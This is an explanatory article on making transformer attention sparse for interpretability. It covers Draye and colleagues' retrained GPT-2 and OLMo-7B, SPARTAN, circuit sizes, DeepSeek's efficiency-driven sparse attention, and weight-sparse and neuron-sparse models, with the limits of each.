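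The sparse model's attention maps resemble the addition method children learn at school. For 27 + 15, the first layer links the position for the last digit of the answer to 7 and 5, and the position for the digit before it to 2 and 1. Because 7 + 5 is more than 9, the second layer adds a link that brings in the carried 1. It does not add this link for 21 + 15, which has nothing to carry.

A reader who can add can follow this, but only after learning what the layers do. By the second layer, a hidden state contains the result of earlier computation, so a link that retrieves the carry refers to the sum of 7 and 5, not to the symbol at that position.

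The example is also slightly too favourable to the method, because Draye and colleagues trained the sparse adder separately, with a fixed penalty, instead of converting the ordinary one. It shows that a penalty on links can lead a network to a readable solution, but not that retraining would make the ordinary adder readable.

### How much attention disappeared

For the main experiments, the researchers retrained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion. Each run used a single graphics processor.

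| Model | Original loss | Highest loss allowed | Links still active | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 7 days |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits. The claim in the paper's abstract that the original loss was kept is nearly right. The typical probability of the correct next token (a geometric mean) fell from about 3.1% to 3.0% for GPT-2 and from 10.5% to 10.1% for OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with a Llama model and texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the sparse version found a hidden piece of information 91.9% of the time and the ordinary version 91.8%.

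These percentages leave very few links per head in GPT-2. In a text of 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 possible links, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the percentages refer to those links, fewer than five per head remain, or about 660 across the model's 144 heads. The same calculation for OLMo-7B, a much larger model, gives about 590,000 active links in a text of 512 tokens, or more than 1,000 per token. That is too many to simply show to a reader, so someone still has to find the links that matter for a particular answer.

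### Smaller circuits

Specialists call such a selection a circuit, meaning a set of a model's parts that is enough, or nearly enough, to produce a particular behaviour. To find one, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts. In one pair, the original prompt is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which the model has to complete with a number above 63. The altered prompt changes 1363 to 1301, which allows many more numbers.

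The researchers replaced each head's activity, one head at a time, with its activity on the altered prompt. They ranked the heads by how far this reduced the model's preference for correct answers. They then kept only the highest-ranked heads, froze the rest, and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of the original preference. They did the same for individual links.

One task was to repeat a string of letters. The ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads, and the sparse version needed 9. In most of those 9 heads, each token attended to a single token a fixed distance back, which is what copying a repeated string requires. Across all the tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

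The reduction in heads is better evidence than the reduction in links, because the penalty doesn't require fewer heads. The sparse GPT-2 has only about one link for every 450 in the original, so its circuits have fewer links partly because there are fewer to choose from. The exact counts are less certain, because the ranking tests heads one at a time. Two heads that do the same job can each look unimportant, just as deleting either "dreadful" or "boring" may change nothing. The smallest sufficient circuit could therefore be smaller than either count, particularly in the ordinary model, where the same work is spread across more heads.

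A smaller circuit gives a specialist fewer parts to examine and test, and it saves computing time. Draye and colleagues also used a second method, which describes a model's internal activity as "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as size. They used it to find which heads carry the influence of one feature to another. Closed links contribute exactly nothing in this analysis, so the researchers could skip them, which cut the time per prompt from several hours to several minutes. On average, 90% of the influence passed through 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model.

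### Do sparse links match real dependencies?

A short list of links is useful only if it contains the right ones. The best evidence on this comes from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), the earlier system that supplied the gates and the limit on the loss. (This is Anson Lei, not the Tao Lei who introduced rationalizers.) SPARTAN is a transformer trained to predict how objects in a scene will move. Two of the datasets came from simulations, a version of the video game Pong and a world of balls, ladders and cannons, so the researchers knew which objects affected which.

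They counted the missing and superfluous links in each model's map. The sparse model averaged 1.51 errors in Pong and 1.17 in the other simulation. An ordinary transformer averaged 6.37 and 6.29, even though the researchers converted its weights into links using the threshold that worked best for it. The sparse model's predictions were at least as accurate in both simulations and changed much less when the researchers removed irrelevant objects, which suggests that the model did not use those objects.

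This is encouraging, but the inputs were unusually tidy. Each one represented a single object, and the researchers encoded it separately, much as Pandey and colleagues' network processed each photograph in a mosaic by itself. A language model, by contrast, mixes information between words from the first layer onwards.

### What a lay reader would see

Draye and colleagues' most detailed example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which GPT-2 completes with "small". Five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. All five linked the last position to the word "large".

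If a product turned those five links into an attention map, "large" would be dark and "opposite" would be white. A reader might conclude that the model had simply associated "large" with "small". But the researchers found that features for opposition, mostly located at the word "opposite", helped direct these heads to "large". So "opposite" was part of the reason for the answer, as "not" was in "not a good film", even though the map would leave it white. Specialists discovered this by analysing what went into each query and key, which the map does not show.

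Lei and colleagues had a partial remedy, which was to count paths through the whole network instead of links in one layer:

$$\bar{A} = (A_L + I)\cdots(A_2 + I)(A_1 + I)$$

The calculation resembles attention rollout, with $I$ again the identity matrix, but each entry of $\bar{A}$ counts the paths information can take from one position to another. If information moves from "not" to "good" in the first layer, and from "good" to the final position in the second, $\bar{A}$ records one path from "not" to the final position, although no link joins them directly.

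SPARTAN's training penalised the number of paths, whereas Draye and colleagues penalised only the number of links. The relay through "good" uses two links, the same number as linking both words directly to the final position. A penalty on links treats these arrangements as equal, although the direct one would be much easier to read. A penalty on paths is larger for the relay, which has three paths instead of two. Draye and colleagues reported how many heads and links a circuit needs, but those counts don't show how many words can reach an answer, which would matter more to a lay reader.

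Retraining also changes the model that the map describes. When the researchers compared the most important heads in the ordinary and sparse versions of GPT-2, 40% to 50% were the same. For individual links, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. The researchers accept this because they wanted a simpler model, not a record of how the old one worked. A company could honestly show sparse maps to users if it also ran the sparse model. If it kept the ordinary model and took only the maps from the sparse one, the maps would often misdescribe how the ordinary model produced its answers.

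Draye and colleagues report no tests with people in the main paper or its appendices. They call the models interpretable in the sense that the circuits are smaller and, in the examples they printed, easier for researchers to follow. They warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

### Sparse attention that saves computing time

Many recent language models use sparse attention for a different reason, which is to reduce computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a version that needs less computation. A small, fast component scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. For a text of $L$ tokens and a selection of $k$ tokens,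 the work done by the main attention grows with $L \times k$ instead of $L^2$.

All the heads share the same selection of up to 2,048 tokens, and each gives those tokens its own weights. In a text of 128,000 tokens, this selection leaves out more than 98% of the positions for a token near the end. But a film review has far fewer than 2,048 tokens, so the model selects all of it and softmax gives every word some weight. A reader would see the whole review in shades of grey, as with ordinary attention.

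In the successor model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), attention first compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry and then selects among the entries. A large weight on an entry therefore points to a short stretch of text rather than a single word. The purpose is again efficiency. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needs, and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values.

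Draye and colleagues considered the same kind of selection but rejected it for their purpose. They write that imposing it on a trained model damages performance, and that it gives every token the same number of links, while many tokens in their sparse GPT-2 need none. A product that advertises "sparse attention" is therefore probably promising speed or lower cost, and readers cannot tell from the term whether anyone can read its attention maps.

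### Sparse parameters and sparse neurons

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made a different part of the model sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they set most of the model's parameters to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Researchers also call parameters "weights", but these are fixed after training, whereas the model computes attention weights afresh for each text. They trained the models on computer code, and the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar accuracy.

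One of these circuits closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The researchers found that it detects opening brackets and averages the result over the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability. These specialists had used the circuit to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, which crowdworkers given highlights have rarely managed.

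The researchers spent roughly a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. They also call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked a language model to describe when individual parameters matter, then tested the descriptions on new text. A short description held up reliably for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero parameters in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparsity helped, but most nonzero parameters in the sparse models still had no short description that worked reliably.

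*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead limits how many neurons can be active at once in a small model that writes children's stories. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce the model's prediction, with a median of 12. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat". Some of them responded to the words before the gap and others to the idea of hunger. A lay reader could probably understand that summary of what the neurons respond to, but a researcher had to write it.

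### How specialists judge the approach

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on the internal workings of neural networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They discuss two works on making attention sparse for the sake of interpretation, SPARTAN and the study by Draye and colleagues, and judge both favourably. Draye is one of the survey's many authors. They say that the method makes attention patterns interpretable, and that its main limitation is the need to fine-tune a trained model. They add that methods of this general kind do not yet make a model's computation "completely or immediately understandable".

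That caution fits the evidence better than a plain statement that the patterns become interpretable, because the evidence consists of smaller circuits and a few worked examples. The survey also suggests that many ordinary attention patterns may be "redundant noise", because models can do without them. The small overlap between old and new links suggests another explanation, which is that days of retraining moved much of GPT-2's work to different links. The links it lost may well have mattered to the original model.
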